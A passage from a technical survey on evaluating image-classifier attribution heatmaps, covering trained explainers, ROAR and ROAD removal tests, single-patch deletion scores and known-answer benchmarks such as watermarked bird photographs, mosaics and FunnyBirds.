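| Grad-CAM++ | 0.484 | 0.321 | 0.502 | 0.254 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 |

NEMt also trains a second network, but to find a small sufficient set of pixels rather than to rank them. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four networks but fifth of nine methods on VGG16. On ResNet-50, its lead over RISE was modest. Five further training runs scored between 0.581 and 0.602, all below the 0.607 in the main results, and the lowest of these would have reduced the lead to 0.013. The paper's text gives the lead over NEMt on ConvNeXt as 0.095, but the paper's own scores give 0.028.

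The numbers are also hard to compare with those in other papers because the paper's deletion formula removes the least important pixels first, whereas the usual test removes the most important first.

Ra-NEM takes a few thousandths of a second per photograph on ResNet-50, while RISE takes more than nine seconds. Schinagl and colleagues trained a similar method, AHA, directly on the insertion and deletion curves. On the Vision Transformer, it scored 0.473 for insertion minus deletion, slightly below TIS at 0.496. Three additional training steps on each test photograph raised AHA's score to 0.527.

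### Whether a trained score is evidence of faithfulness

The argument for accepting these scores is that if important pixels are the ones whose removal changes the output most, a method that finds them better is more faithful, even if its training rewarded finding them. The test photographs were also new to both methods, so neither could have memorised the answers.

Some of the gains carry over to conditions absent from training. A version of Ra-NEM trained only with noise scored 0.465 on ConvNeXt when tested with zero and blur, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with all three fills. Møller and colleagues also measured how much of the image they had to cover before the predicted class changed. On ResNet-50, they had to cover 17% with Ra-NEM's ranking, 24% with RISE's and 31% with that of Integrated Gradients. However, this test is closely related and used one of the training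 fills.

The main objection is that a method can learn to exploit the test. A classifier may react strongly to particular arrangements of pixels and fill that are irrelevant to how it labels ordinary photographs. Schinagl and colleagues warn that training on individual pixels could lead AHA to exploit fine-grained artefacts and weaknesses of the classifier, so they train it on larger regions and vary the grid. That should reduce the problem, but deletion and insertion scores cannot show whether it remains.

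A single ranking of pixels also cannot always identify the best set of every size. Suppose a sparrow's breast spot is the best single clue, but its tail and bill together are the best pair. No ranking can put the spot first and the tail and bill in the top two places. Møller and colleagues prove that optimising the curve finds the best set of every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one, and they concede that this condition is unrealistic for many classifiers. The objection applies to every heatmap meant to rank pixels, whether trained or not.

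The most troubling result for the trained methods is that an explainer can score well on a classifier it wasn't trained to explain. Schinagl and colleagues trained AHA to explain one Vision Transformer, ViT-B/32, and then used its heatmaps to explain another, ViT-B/16. The heatmaps scored 0.650 for insertion minus deletion, compared with 0.715 for a version of AHA trained to explain ViT-B/16. TIS, which computes its heatmaps directly from ViT-B/16, scored 0.565, apparently on the same photographs.

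The two transformers may rely on much the same evidence, as Schinagl and colleagues suggest, in which case the transferred heatmaps could be largely faithful to both. But an explainer might also do well by learning where the evidence for a class usually lies, without knowing much about the particular classifier. The unrefined version of AHA receives only the photograph and the class, so resetting the classifier's weights after training would not change the heatmaps it produces. Ra-NEM is less open to this objection because it uses the classifier's activations. On ResNet-50, its heatmaps had a rank correlation of only 0.09 with those it produced after the researchers randomised the network.

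Schinagl and colleagues also added a small white circle to every ImageNet training photograph of sunglasses and trained a classifier further on the modified dataset. The classifier then correctly labelled every test photograph of sunglasses that contained a circle. An AHA explainer trained on the original classifier marked the usual features of the class but missed the circle. Training the explainer on the photograph for up to five steps with the altered classifier shifted its heatmap towards the circle.

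A high score on the curves is therefore good evidence that a method has found pixels with a strong effect under the fills tested. It is weaker evidence that those pixels explain the original prediction, and weaker still when the method trained on the same curves. Comparing trained and untrained methods on these scores alone is also unfair to the untrained ones. The trained methods' scores still show how much room for improvement there is. On ConvNeXt, a ranking with a score of at least 0.468 exists, so RISE's 0.253 is far from the best a heatmap could achieve on this test.

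## Keeping altered images familiar to the classifier

Researchers have tried to stop unfamiliar images from distorting removal tests by training the classifier on altered photographs or by altering the photographs less conspicuously. These remedies reduce the distortion but introduce new sources of error.

### Removing pixels and retraining

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed the most thorough remedy, ROAR (Remove and Retrain). The evaluator computes a heatmap for every training and test image and replaces the highest-ranked pixels, say 30% of each image, with the dataset's average colour. They then train a new network from scratch on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images. A larger loss of accuracy means a better heatmap. Because the new network trained on altered images,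 the replaced pixels should no longer cause errors merely by being unfamiliar.

When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, the original ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 0.5%. A network retrained on such images reached 63.5%, so the remaining 10% of the pixels still held most of the evidence needed for the labels.

Another test of ROAR used artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of which carried information about the label. It removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Without retraining, accuracy still fell quickly, which made this ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until only the four informative inputs were left.

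The main experiments tested 18 attribution methods and variants on ImageNet, food photographs, and Birdsnap, a fine-grained bird dataset. The table gives the classifier's percentage accuracy after retraining with 90% of the pixels removed, where lower accuracy indicates a better attribution method.

| Order of removal | ImageNet | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 76.7 | 66.7 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 |
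| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 9.2 |

The three standard methods did worse than both a random order and an edge detector that doesn't use the classifier. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute the gradient for 15 noisy copies of the photograph. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squared gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance.

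The standard methods did poorly partly because Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels by their signed scores, which put pixels with large negative scores last. When they squared the scores first, which gives the same order as dropping the signs, all three standard methods moved slightly ahead of the random order. With 10% of the pixels removed on Birdsnap, Guided Backpropagation lowered accuracy more than the random order did (to 58.5%, compared with 60.1%), which contradicts the paper's claim that the standard methods lost at every level of removal.

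ROAR takes a lot of computation because it requires training new networks for every method and every share of pixels removed, and repeating each training run several times to average out chance differences. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks on each of 540 altered datasets, or 2,700 in all. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) needed 120 networks to compare eight methods and reports results only on CIFAR10, because so many training runs were not feasible on ImageNet.

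### A new network that can read the gaps

ROAR measures the accuracy of a different network from the one the heatmap explains. If the original classifier recognises huskies by the snow and the evaluator removes the snow from every training photograph, a network trained on the altered photographs can learn to recognise the dog's face instead. Its accuracy then hardly falls, so a heatmap that faithfully highlighted the snow gets a bad score.

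Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network is not the original one. They argue that if accuracy falls, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. If accuracy doesn't fall, other pixels may have carried the same information. *GANMEX* (2020) therefore describes ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the dataset's key features. That is legitimate to measure, but it doesn't show whether the method is faithful to a particular classifier.

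The gaps can also reveal the class. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a classifier that has to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good heatmap marks the object, so the evaluator removes it. A new network trained on the altered images then only has to learn which side the gap is on, so its accuracy stays high and the good heatmap scores badly.

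They describe the problem with mutual information, $I$, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. Let $C$ be the class, $x'$ the altered image, and $M$ the mask that records which pixels are missing. Then

$$I(x';C) = I(C;x' \mid M) + I(C;M) - I(C;M \mid x')$$

The left side limits how accurate the new network can become. The first term on the right is the class information in the remaining pixels, which ROAR should measure. The second is the class information in the shape of the mask. The last is the class information the mask would add for an observer who already has the altered image. If the fill is a single colour, the mask is easy to see in the altered image, so the last term is zero and the left side includes all of the mask's class information.

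Rong and colleagues tested how much a mask's shape reveals about an image's class by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR10 masks alone, with no pixel values. With masks from Integrated Gradients combined with SmoothGrad, the network labelled almost 80% of the images correctly, compared with about 85% for a network trained on the full images.

Song, Cha and Seo (2023) found in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* that processing finished heatmaps without using the classifier or the data often improved the ROAR score, even though it cannot add information about the classifier. They traced this to a further bias in ROAR, a preference for blurry masks, which they observed on CIFAR10, photographs of house numbers and CUB. Blurring gathers the removed pixels into larger patches, which are probably harder to reconstruct from their surroundings than scattered dots. This preference may have helped SmoothGrad-Squared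 and VarGrad, which appeared to remove whole objects in Hooker and colleagues' examples. Evaluators who use ROAR should therefore include a blurred copy of each heatmap as a control.

### Filling gaps from their surroundings

Rong and colleagues' own remedy, ROAD (Remove and Debias), makes the gaps harder to spot. It fills each missing pixel $p$ with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_p = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{q \in D(p)} x_q + \frac{1}{12}\sum_{q \in E(p)} x_q$$

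$D(p)$ contains the four pixels directly beside, above and below $p$, and $E(p)$ contains the four diagonal ones. If two pixels in each group have the value 0.8 and the other two have 0.2, the missing pixel is set to 2/6 + 2/12 = 0.5. When neighbouring pixels are missing too, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little random noise so that a network cannot recognise filled pixels by their exact averages.

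ROAD doesn't retrain the network. On CIFAR10, testing one attribution method took 33 seconds, compared with 3,903 seconds for ROAR. Rong and colleagues justify skipping retraining by showing that it makes little difference to the ranking of attribution methods when removed pixels are filled in using their neighbours. The rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84 when they removed the most relevant pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least relevant first. With a single-colour fill, the correlations were only 0.15 and 0.09.

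Removing pixels in both orders also provides a score. If $p_k^{\text{least}}$ and $p_k^{\text{most}}$ are the probabilities of the target class after removing a share $k$ of the pixels, starting with the least or the most relevant, Domeniconi and colleagues define the score as the average gap:

$$\mathrm{ROAD} = \frac{1}{|K|}\sum_{k \in K}\left(p_k^{\text{least}} - p_k^{\text{most}}\right)$$

The shares of pixels removed are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Suppose the probability of "song sparrow" at these shares is 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 when the least relevant pixels are removed first, and 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 when the most relevant are removed first. The gaps are 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3, and the score is their mean, 0.425. A random ranking scores about zero, because removing pixels from either end of it has about the same effect.

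A good method should do well in both orders. Rong and colleagues ranked eight methods for each order and computed the rank correlation between the two rankings. They used CIFAR10 and Food-101, a set of larger photographs of dishes.

| Fill | CIFAR10, retrained | CIFAR10, not retrained | Food-101, retrained | Food-101, not retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average colour | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.26 | 0.32 |
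| Neighbours and noise | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.26 | −0.03 |

On CIFAR10, the new fill made two unrelated rankings fairly similar. On Food-101 without retraining, which is how evaluators use ROAD, it eliminated the modest agreement that the single colour had given. Rong and colleagues point out that the methods' curves were very close on this dataset, so small differences could change the ranking. They add that perfect agreement may not be desirable, since a method can be better at finding irrelevant pixels than relevant ones. Still, Food-101 is much more like ImageNet or CUB than CIFAR10 is. Evaluators of ImageNet or CUB classifiers should report the two orders separately, because the average gap can hide a disagreement between them.

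The filled images also become less familiar to the classifier as more pixels are removed. When Rong and colleagues removed the top 10% of pixels in CIFAR10 images, using Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad, the original network was 68% accurate and a retrained one was 70% accurate. With 50% removed, the accuracies were 46% and 68%. Much of this difference probably comes from unfamiliar images, though the retrained network may also have learned to use other evidence. Results are therefore more trustworthy when fewer pixels are removed.

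On a bird photograph, filling removed pixels from their neighbours can restore what the evaluator meant to remove. If a heatmap marks only the middle of a sparrow's dark breast spot, the fill comes from the dark rim and the spot reappears. If the heatmap marks the whole spot, the fill takes on the colour of the surrounding breast and the spot disappears. Rong and colleagues also tried filling the gaps with a generative model, which hid them better but added new patterns to a dog's body and left visible artefacts when most of the image was missing. Song and colleagues found that both ROAD and ROAR favour blurry masks.

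### Leaving out patches

A Vision Transformer may not need a fill. It turns each patch of the image into a list of numbers that includes the patch's position, so the evaluator can leave some patches out and the network can process the rest. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. If the evaluator drops 20, the network processes the other 176. A convolutional network cannot do this, because its filters need a value at every position.

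In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) use the term missingness bias for the errors caused by blacking out pixels to represent their absence. They found that dropping patches from a transformer's input avoids these errors and makes diagnosing the network's faults more reliable.

Filling patches with a sensible value may give much of the benefit of blocking them inside the network. In the breast MRI experiments by Poolpol and colleagues, filling patches with each scan's lowest intensity separated Grad-CAM from a random order almost as well as blocking them did. This separation shows that the test can distinguish a method from chance, but not that it ranks methods correctly. With blocked patches, Grad-CAM and another method, Gradient Attention Rollout, tied over the whole deletion curve, though Gradient Attention Rollout was slightly ahead over the first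 30%.

Dropping patches can also produce unfamiliar images if the transformer was trained only on complete photographs. The patches are coarse for fine-grained work, since a 12-pixel breast spot can straddle four of them.

### Deleting one patch at a time

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, combine a little retraining with very small alterations. Their in-domain single-deletion score (IDSDS) works as follows:

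1. Divide each image into a grid of 16 square patches. In half of the training images, replace one randomly chosen patch with the fill, and train the existing classifier further on this mixture.
2. For each test image, delete one patch at a time and record how much the class score falls.
3. Compute a heatmap for the complete image and add up its scores within each patch.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the 16 falls and the 16 sums, and average it over all test images.

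If $a_{n,m}$ is the sum of the heatmap's scores in patch $m$ of image $n$, and $\Delta_{n,m}$ is the fall in the class score when that patch is missing, then

$$\mathrm{IDSDS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \rho\big((a_{n,1},\dots,a_{n,16}),\,(\Delta_{n,1},\dots,\Delta_{n,16})\big)$$

where $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation. Take a simplified image with four patches. Deleting the breast, head, branch and sky lowers the class score by 3.0, 1.5, 0.2 and −0.1, and the heatmap's sums are 5, 1, 2 and 0. The heatmap has the head and the branch in the wrong order, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8.

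The training images now have the same kinds of gaps as the test images. The gaps are placed at random, so they give no information about the class. The same fine-tuned classifier can be used to test every attribution method, whereas ROAR requires training new classifiers for each one. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on ImageNet took about seven hours.

Hesse and colleagues scored 23 methods and variants on ImageNet: 19 on a ResNet-50, two designed for Vision Transformers, and two classifiers that produce their own explanations. The table lists some of them, along with the scores on the ResNet-50 before the extra training.

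| Method | With extra training | Without |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-33 (self-explaining) | 0.797 | – |
| B-cos ResNet-50 (self-explaining) | 0.314 | – |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from noise | 0.255 | 0.261 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.236 | 0.342 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.213 | 0.319 |
| Integrated Gradients, starting from zero | 0.196 | 0.208 |
| RISE | 0.131 | 0.192 |
| Plain gradient, signs dropped | 0.127 | 0.183 |
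| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad-Squared | 0.075 | 0.168 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.070 | 0.056 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.049 | 0.090 |

Grad-CAM ranked first on the original network, but Integrated Gradients overtook it after the extra training. The two rankings were otherwise similar, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The choice of fill hardly affected the results. The ranking with zeros correlated at 0.99 with the ranking for noise and at 0.96 with the ranking for blur. Picard and colleagues found ordinary deletion scores far less stable, although they tested more fills and other methods.

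BagNet's high score follows largely from its design. It scores squares of 33 by 33 pixels separately and averages the results, so deleting a patch affects only the squares that overlap it. Its heatmap consists of those scores. B-cos is closer to an ordinary network, and its lead over Integrated Gradients is much smaller.

Dropping the signs of the pixel scores helped in ROAR. Here, it lowered the score of the best version of Integrated Gradients from 0.255 to 0.125, though it slightly helped some of the weakest methods. One likely reason is that positive and negative scores in a noisy patch of 3,136 pixels cancel out when the signs are kept, but all count as importance when the signs are dropped. Hesse and colleagues suspect that the amount of the image removed also matters. Unsigned scores did better in ordinary deletion, which removes much of the image, but the signed versions of Integrated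 Gradients and Gradient × Input did better when they recomputed the heatmap after every step to keep it up to date.

The single-deletion test's results differ most from ROAR's for SmoothGrad-Squared. In Hooker and colleagues' ROAR test on ImageNet, applying SmoothGrad-Squared to Integrated Gradients cut the retrained network's accuracy to 29%, against 68% for Integrated Gradients alone. In the single-deletion test, the combination scored less than half as much as Integrated Gradients alone. Both tests are supposed to keep the altered images familiar to the classifier, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to explain the difference. ROAR's bias toward blurry masks could explain some of it.

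The single-deletion score uses a narrow definition of importance because it measures how well a method agrees with occlusion. An occlusion heatmap made with the same 16 patches and the same fill would score exactly 1, since its values would be the same ones the test compares heatmaps against. Like occlusion, the score undervalues features that can substitute for each other, such as a bird's head and wing.

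The test is also too coarse to show whether the classifier used a breast spot or the streaks around it, because each patch is 56 pixels wide. Hesse and colleagues tried 64 smaller patches, but most methods then scored between 0 and 0.06.

The score is a rank correlation, so it doesn't depend on how confident a classifier is, and evaluators can use it to compare classifiers. Most methods scored higher on VGG-16 (72% accuracy) than on ResNet-50 (77%), and lower still on the Vision Transformer (83%). Scores were also lower on deeper ResNets. Removing batch normalisation and bias terms raised the scores but cut accuracy from 76.9% to 73.3%. Hesse and colleagues take this as evidence of a trade-off between accuracy and explainability. But an occlusion heatmap could score 1 on any of these networks, so the trade-off applies to the attribution methods they tested and not necessarily to the networks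 themselves.

### Whether it is still the same classifier

The extra training changes the classifier, so the result may not apply to the original. Hesse and colleagues compared ResNet-50 before and after this training. Accuracy on complete photographs rose from 76.1% to 76.9%. The probability of the target class differed by 0.049 on average between the two versions, compared with 0.133 between a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16. The Grad-CAM heatmaps differed by 0.047, compared with 0.193. A few randomly chosen feature maps in the last convolutional layer also responded to much the same photographs in both versions.

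These comparisons show that the extra training didn't change the network drastically. But the difference between two networks of different design is a lenient standard, and a small average can hide large changes on a few photographs. The original and retrained networks also behave quite differently when part of the image is missing. With the most damaging patch deleted from each photograph, accuracy rose from 42% to 54% after the extra training. The network may only have stopped reacting to the grey square, or it may also have learned to use other features, in which case it no longer relies on quite the same evidence as the original. For example, a bird classifier that depended on the breast spot might learn to use the tail as well.

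An evaluator could partly separate these effects by training a second copy for the same length of time on complete photographs only. If that copy differs from the original just as much, the deletions did not cause the difference. The question does not arise if the developers adopt the further-trained classifier as their working model.

### Choosing a remedy

| Situation | Remedy | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
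| Fixed convolutional network, small budget | ROAD | Rely on small shares of removed pixels; report both orders |
| Fixed Vision Transformer, small budget | Dropping patches | Compare with a second fill; include a random order |
| Time for one further round of training | Single-deletion score | Compare the classifier before and after |
| Budget for dozens of training runs per method | ROAR, if the question is which features of the dataset matter | Include a blurred copy of each heatmap |

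The team with the bird classifier already has to train its network on CUB, so it can delete random patches during that training. At the speed Hesse and colleagues report, 30 passes through CUB's 5,994 training photographs would take about two minutes. If the team then uses this network in the survey, the single-deletion score applies to the classifier it relies on. The team would still need a finer method to test small features such as the breast spot.

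## Building tests whose answer is known

Removal tests show how a classifier reacts to altered images, but they don't provide a correct heatmap to compare against. In a known-answer test, researchers build the images, the classifier or both so that they know which features the classifier relies on. The drawback is that these tests are further from ordinary photographs.

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, point out that a "known answer" can mean either the features that determine the label in the data or the features that influence a particular model's output. Faithfulness concerns the features that influence the output, but designing the images establishes only which features determine the label.

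### An accurate classifier may ignore the planted feature

Researchers who build known-answer tests often assume that an accurate classifier must be using the feature they planted. *AttributionLab* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which a network was trained on two images. One had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the top left edge, and the other had a circle in the centre and another near the lower right edge. The network labelled both images correctly, and still did so when shown only the objects near the edge, but it got one wrong when shown only the central objects. A test that counted both objects as the correct answer would have penalised a faithful heatmap for leaving out the central one.

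Two training images are an extreme case, but the same problem can occur with photographs. One earlier test used dog and bird photographs in which the background always matched the label, and the researchers treated the background as the correct explanation. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found that a network trained on this dataset was accurate when shown only the background and also when shown only the animal. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues note more generally in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (2026) that training does not guarantee that a model will use every relevant feature. If two features carry the same information, the model may ignore one completely.

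Confirming the answer with an attribution method is also a poor solution. *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023) defines the importance of every pixel in a set of synthetic images. It reports that LIME was highly faithful in this setting, then supports the defined values by showing that LIME's heatmaps closely resemble them. Even so, a benchmark that relies on LIME to confirm its answers cannot fairly rank LIME against other methods.

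### Planted features in bird photographs

Zhou and colleagues make sure the classifier uses the planted feature by making all other features useless. Suppose the feature is a watermark and the photographs show common terns and Forster's terns, which look similar. The researchers first randomly label each photograph positive or negative, so the bird's appearance no longer predicts the label. They then add the watermark to every positive photograph.

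In general, each photograph keeps its original label with probability $r$ and gets the other one otherwise. A classifier that ignores the watermark then has an expected accuracy of at most $p^* = \max(r, 1-r)$, which is 50% for random labels. It could do better on a particular test set by luck. The probability that it gets at least $K$ of $N$ photographs right is at most

$$\sum_{n=K}^{N}\binom{N}{n}(p^*)^n(1-p^*)^{N-n}$$

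If 200 test photographs are labelled at random, a network that does not use the watermark has a probability of about $10^{-44}$ of getting 190 or more right. A network with 95% accuracy is therefore using the watermark.

To find pairs of similar species, Zhou and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 on CUB and chose the four pairs it confused most often. They collected 1,200 new photographs per species from Flickr and trained 100 networks from scratch, each on one pair and one of five alterations: a watermark, blur, noise, or a change in brightness or hue. For the 70 networks that were more than 95% accurate, the researchers measured the share of the attribution that fell inside the altered area $F$. This is relevance mass accuracy, except that negative scores also count, by their absolute value. The share should be close to 100%, since nothing outside $F$ predicts the label.

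$F$ must include every place where an alteration could appear, because a classifier can also use the absence of a feature. If positive photographs have a watermark at the top and negative ones have it at the bottom, the classifier may label a photograph negative because the top is empty. A heatmap that marks the empty top edge is then correct.

None of the five methods consistently came close to 100%. The best was SHAP, which estimates a region's importance by averaging its effect over many combinations of hidden and visible regions. It put 69% of its attribution inside the altered area. A random heatmap would have put about 40% there, because the area covered 40% of the image on average. The methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence. This matters for birds because a classifier might recognise one sparrow species by its lack of breast streaks, and a heatmap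 has no obvious way to show this.

SHAP also did better on more visible watermarks. Zhou and colleagues find this worrying because people need explanations most for artefacts that are hard to see. As the networks became more accurate during training, they had to rely more on the alteration, but attribution rose consistently only for SHAP with the watermark.

The researchers also varied $r$ to make the birds' own features partly useful. Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the classifier is perfect. Its accuracy is 0.5 with neither source of evidence, at most 0.8 with the bird alone, and 1 with the watermark, whether or not the bird is visible. The Shapley value averages what a source adds when it comes first and when it comes second. If the bird alone gives the full 0.8, the values are

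$$v(\text{watermark}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1 - 0.5) + (1 - 0.8)\big] = 0.35$$

$$v(\text{bird}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[(0.8 - 0.5) + (1 - 1)\big] = 0.15$$

The watermark should therefore get at least 70% of the attribution, or $1.5 - r$ in general. SHAP's attribution to the watermark fell as $r$ rose, but there was no such trend for the other alterations. The results also did not clearly differ between similar species, like the terns, and distinct ones, like a tern and a crow.

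This design gives strong evidence that the classifier uses the planted feature. We can be less sure that it uses only pixels inside the altered area. A network may have to compare part of a photograph with the rest to recognise that the part is too bright, and a correct explanation would then give the rest some attribution. A network can recognise a watermark without such a comparison, so a watermark makes a cleaner test.

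### Several classes in one picture

Researchers can also get a known answer by combining pictures of different classes. *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019) introduces such a dataset and uses it to test relative claims. If an object is pasted into a scene, a network trained to name objects should rely on the object more than a network trained to name scenes. A relative claim is easier to justify than an exact answer, but Zhou and colleagues warn that a scene network may still use an object that happens to predict the scene, or may ignore the object.

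*Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (Fresz, Loercher and Huber, 2024) uses mosaics of four ImageNet photographs in a 2 by 2 grid, two showing the target class and two showing other classes. The positions are random, so a map that favours the centre does not score higher for it. The basic measure, precision (also called the Focus score), is the share of the positive attribution that falls on photographs of the target class. A random map scores about 0.5.

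Further measures apply to methods that also give negative scores. One is specificity, the share of the total absolute attribution on the other photographs that is negative. Suppose a heatmap for "tabby" puts +6 and −1 on the cats and +2 and −3 on the cars. Its precision is 6/(6 + 2) = 0.75 and its specificity is 3/(2 + 3) = 0.6.

A method can score well on one measure and poorly on the other. B-cos networks, for example, had high precision but a specificity close to zero, because their heatmaps contain hardly any negative scores. On ImageNet mosaics with a ResNet-50, every method had an average specificity below 0.6. Fresz and colleagues recommend LRP and SHAP for ImageNet but find clear weaknesses in both. As with relevance mass, a single marked pixel in the right place is enough for a perfect score.

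Mosaic tests rely on the assumption that the evidence for a class is mostly in the photographs of that class. This is reasonable for cats and sports cars. Fresz and colleagues also tested mosaics of Bernese and Greater Swiss mountain dogs, and precision was much lower, as they had expected, because the breeds share many features. If the classifier uses a black, white and brown coat as evidence for "Bernese mountain dog", a faithful heatmap must also mark the other breed. Ordinary mosaics are therefore a poor test for fine-grained recognition.

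Fresz and colleagues describe an alternative design by Rao and colleagues that guarantees the correct answer is known. Each cell of the grid has its own classification head, the final part of the network, and no information passes between cells. Any attribution outside the relevant cell is therefore wrong, even if a neighbouring cell shows a nearly identical dog. However, this design changes the classifier. Ordinary mosaics leave it unchanged, but they combine photographs in a way that did not occur in its training data.

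### FunnyBirds

In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), who later developed the single-deletion score, built an artificial counterpart to CUB. They designed 26 parts (4 beaks, 3 pairs of eyes, 4 pairs of feet, 9 tails and 6 pairs of wings), which allow 2,592 combinations, and chose 50 of these at random as species. A program attaches the parts to a neutral body and renders the bird with varying viewpoints, lighting and background objects. The dataset has 50,000 training images and 500 test images. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly.

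Because the program draws each scene, it can draw the same bird without its beak. The new image shows whatever was behind the beak, so there is no need for a fill value. Hesse and colleagues removed random parts from the birds in half of the training images so that incomplete birds would be familiar to the classifier. They counted any species that matched the remaining parts as correct.

**Correctness.** The known answer for each part is how far the class score falls when the part is missing. Suppose a complete bird has a class score of 10, and the heatmap's scores within each part add up as follows:

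| Part | Class score without it | Fall | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 6.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Wings | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Tail | 8.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Feet | 9.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Eyes | 9.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The heatmap has the beak and wings in the wrong order, and also the tail and feet. Four parts are each one rank off, so the squared differences add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. The correctness score rescales the average correlation over all $N$ images to between 0 and 1:

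$$\mathrm{Correctness} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\rho_n$$

This bird contributes 0.9. A random heatmap would average 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is much weaker than it looks.

**Completeness.** A part counts as marked if it receives more than a certain share of the total attribution. Suppose the share is 10% and the heatmap also puts 1.5 on a tree, for a total of 13. The beak, wings, feet and tree are then marked. The score combines three checks with a penalty for marking too much:

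- The marked parts should include a set that is sufficient to identify the species. If the beak and wings are sufficient, the result is 1.
- The label should stay the same when only the marked parts remain. If it does, the result is 1.
- The label should change when the marked parts are missing. If it does, the result is again 1.
- The heatmap should not mark anything whose removal lowers the class score by less than 5%. If this applies to the eyes, the tree and two other background objects, the heatmap has wrongly marked one of four, and the result is 0.75.

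The first three results average 1, and completeness is the mean of that average and the fourth result, or (1 + 0.75)/2 = 0.875. For each method, Hesse and colleagues choose the share that gives the best balance, so the score is somewhat generous.

To test contrastivity, the program picks two other species that each share two parts with the bird, for instance one with its beak and tail and one with its wings and feet. The heatmap for the first species should put more attribution on the beak and tail than the heatmap for the second, and the reverse should hold for the wings and feet. The score is the share of these comparisons that are correct, so guessing gives 0.5.

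Only the first completeness check assumes that an accurate classifier uses a sufficient set of parts, and Hesse and colleagues exclude misclassified birds from that check. The other checks measure how the classifier behaves when parts are missing. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, who extended the approach to silhouettes of the same birds, argue that importance measured this way is valid regardless of the classifier's accuracy.

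The answer still depends on how importance is defined. Like the single-deletion score, FunnyBirds undervalues parts that can substitute for each other. Hesse and colleagues also acknowledge that a real network might not treat parts separately.

The main experiments covered 24 combinations of network and explanation method. The table shows completeness, correctness and contrastivity for four methods.

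| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | Vision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.95 / 0.67 / 0.92 | 0.86 / 0.59 / 0.98 | 0.88 / 0.65 / 0.91 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.91 / 0.75 / 0.93 | 0.74 / 0.55 / 0.78 | 0.81 / 0.70 / 0.48 |
| RISE | 0.79 / 0.73 / 0.83 | 0.70 / 0.56 / 0.61 | 0.78 / 0.79 / 0.75 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.84 / 0.55 / 0.69 | 0.58 / 0.54 / 0.80 | 0.54 / 0.51 / 0.67 |

Correctness was the weak point of every method. The methods usually found the important parts but ranked them poorly. On ResNet-50, the correctness of Integrated Gradients corresponds to a rank correlation of only 0.18. BagNet had the highest average of the three scores, at 0.90. ProtoPNet, a prototype classifier, did badly on correctness and contrastivity.

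Integrated Gradients performed best overall among the methods that work on all three networks. Dropping the signs of its scores slightly raised its completeness but lowered its contrastivity, for example from 0.92 to 0.84 on VGG16. Negative scores probably help show which parts do not belong to the target class.

Small differences in the overall average mean little, because the averages for the two methods Hesse and colleagues checked changed by up to 0.039 when they trained the networks a second time. LIME's average of about 0.3 is also misleading. Its completeness was as high as 0.91, but the researchers entered zero for correctness and contrastivity because its heatmaps only divide the image into important and unimportant regions.

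### Networks with a known mechanism

The most direct way to know what a network uses is to write its weights by hand. Zhang and colleagues do this for the simple task of naming the colour that covers the most pixels in an image of coloured patches on a dark background. Their network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters.

It is built from ReLU units that recognise whole numbers. The first function below returns 1 if $x$ is greater than $i$ and 0 otherwise, and the second returns 1 only if $x$ equals $N$:

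$$I_{>i}(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x-i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-i-1)\big)$$

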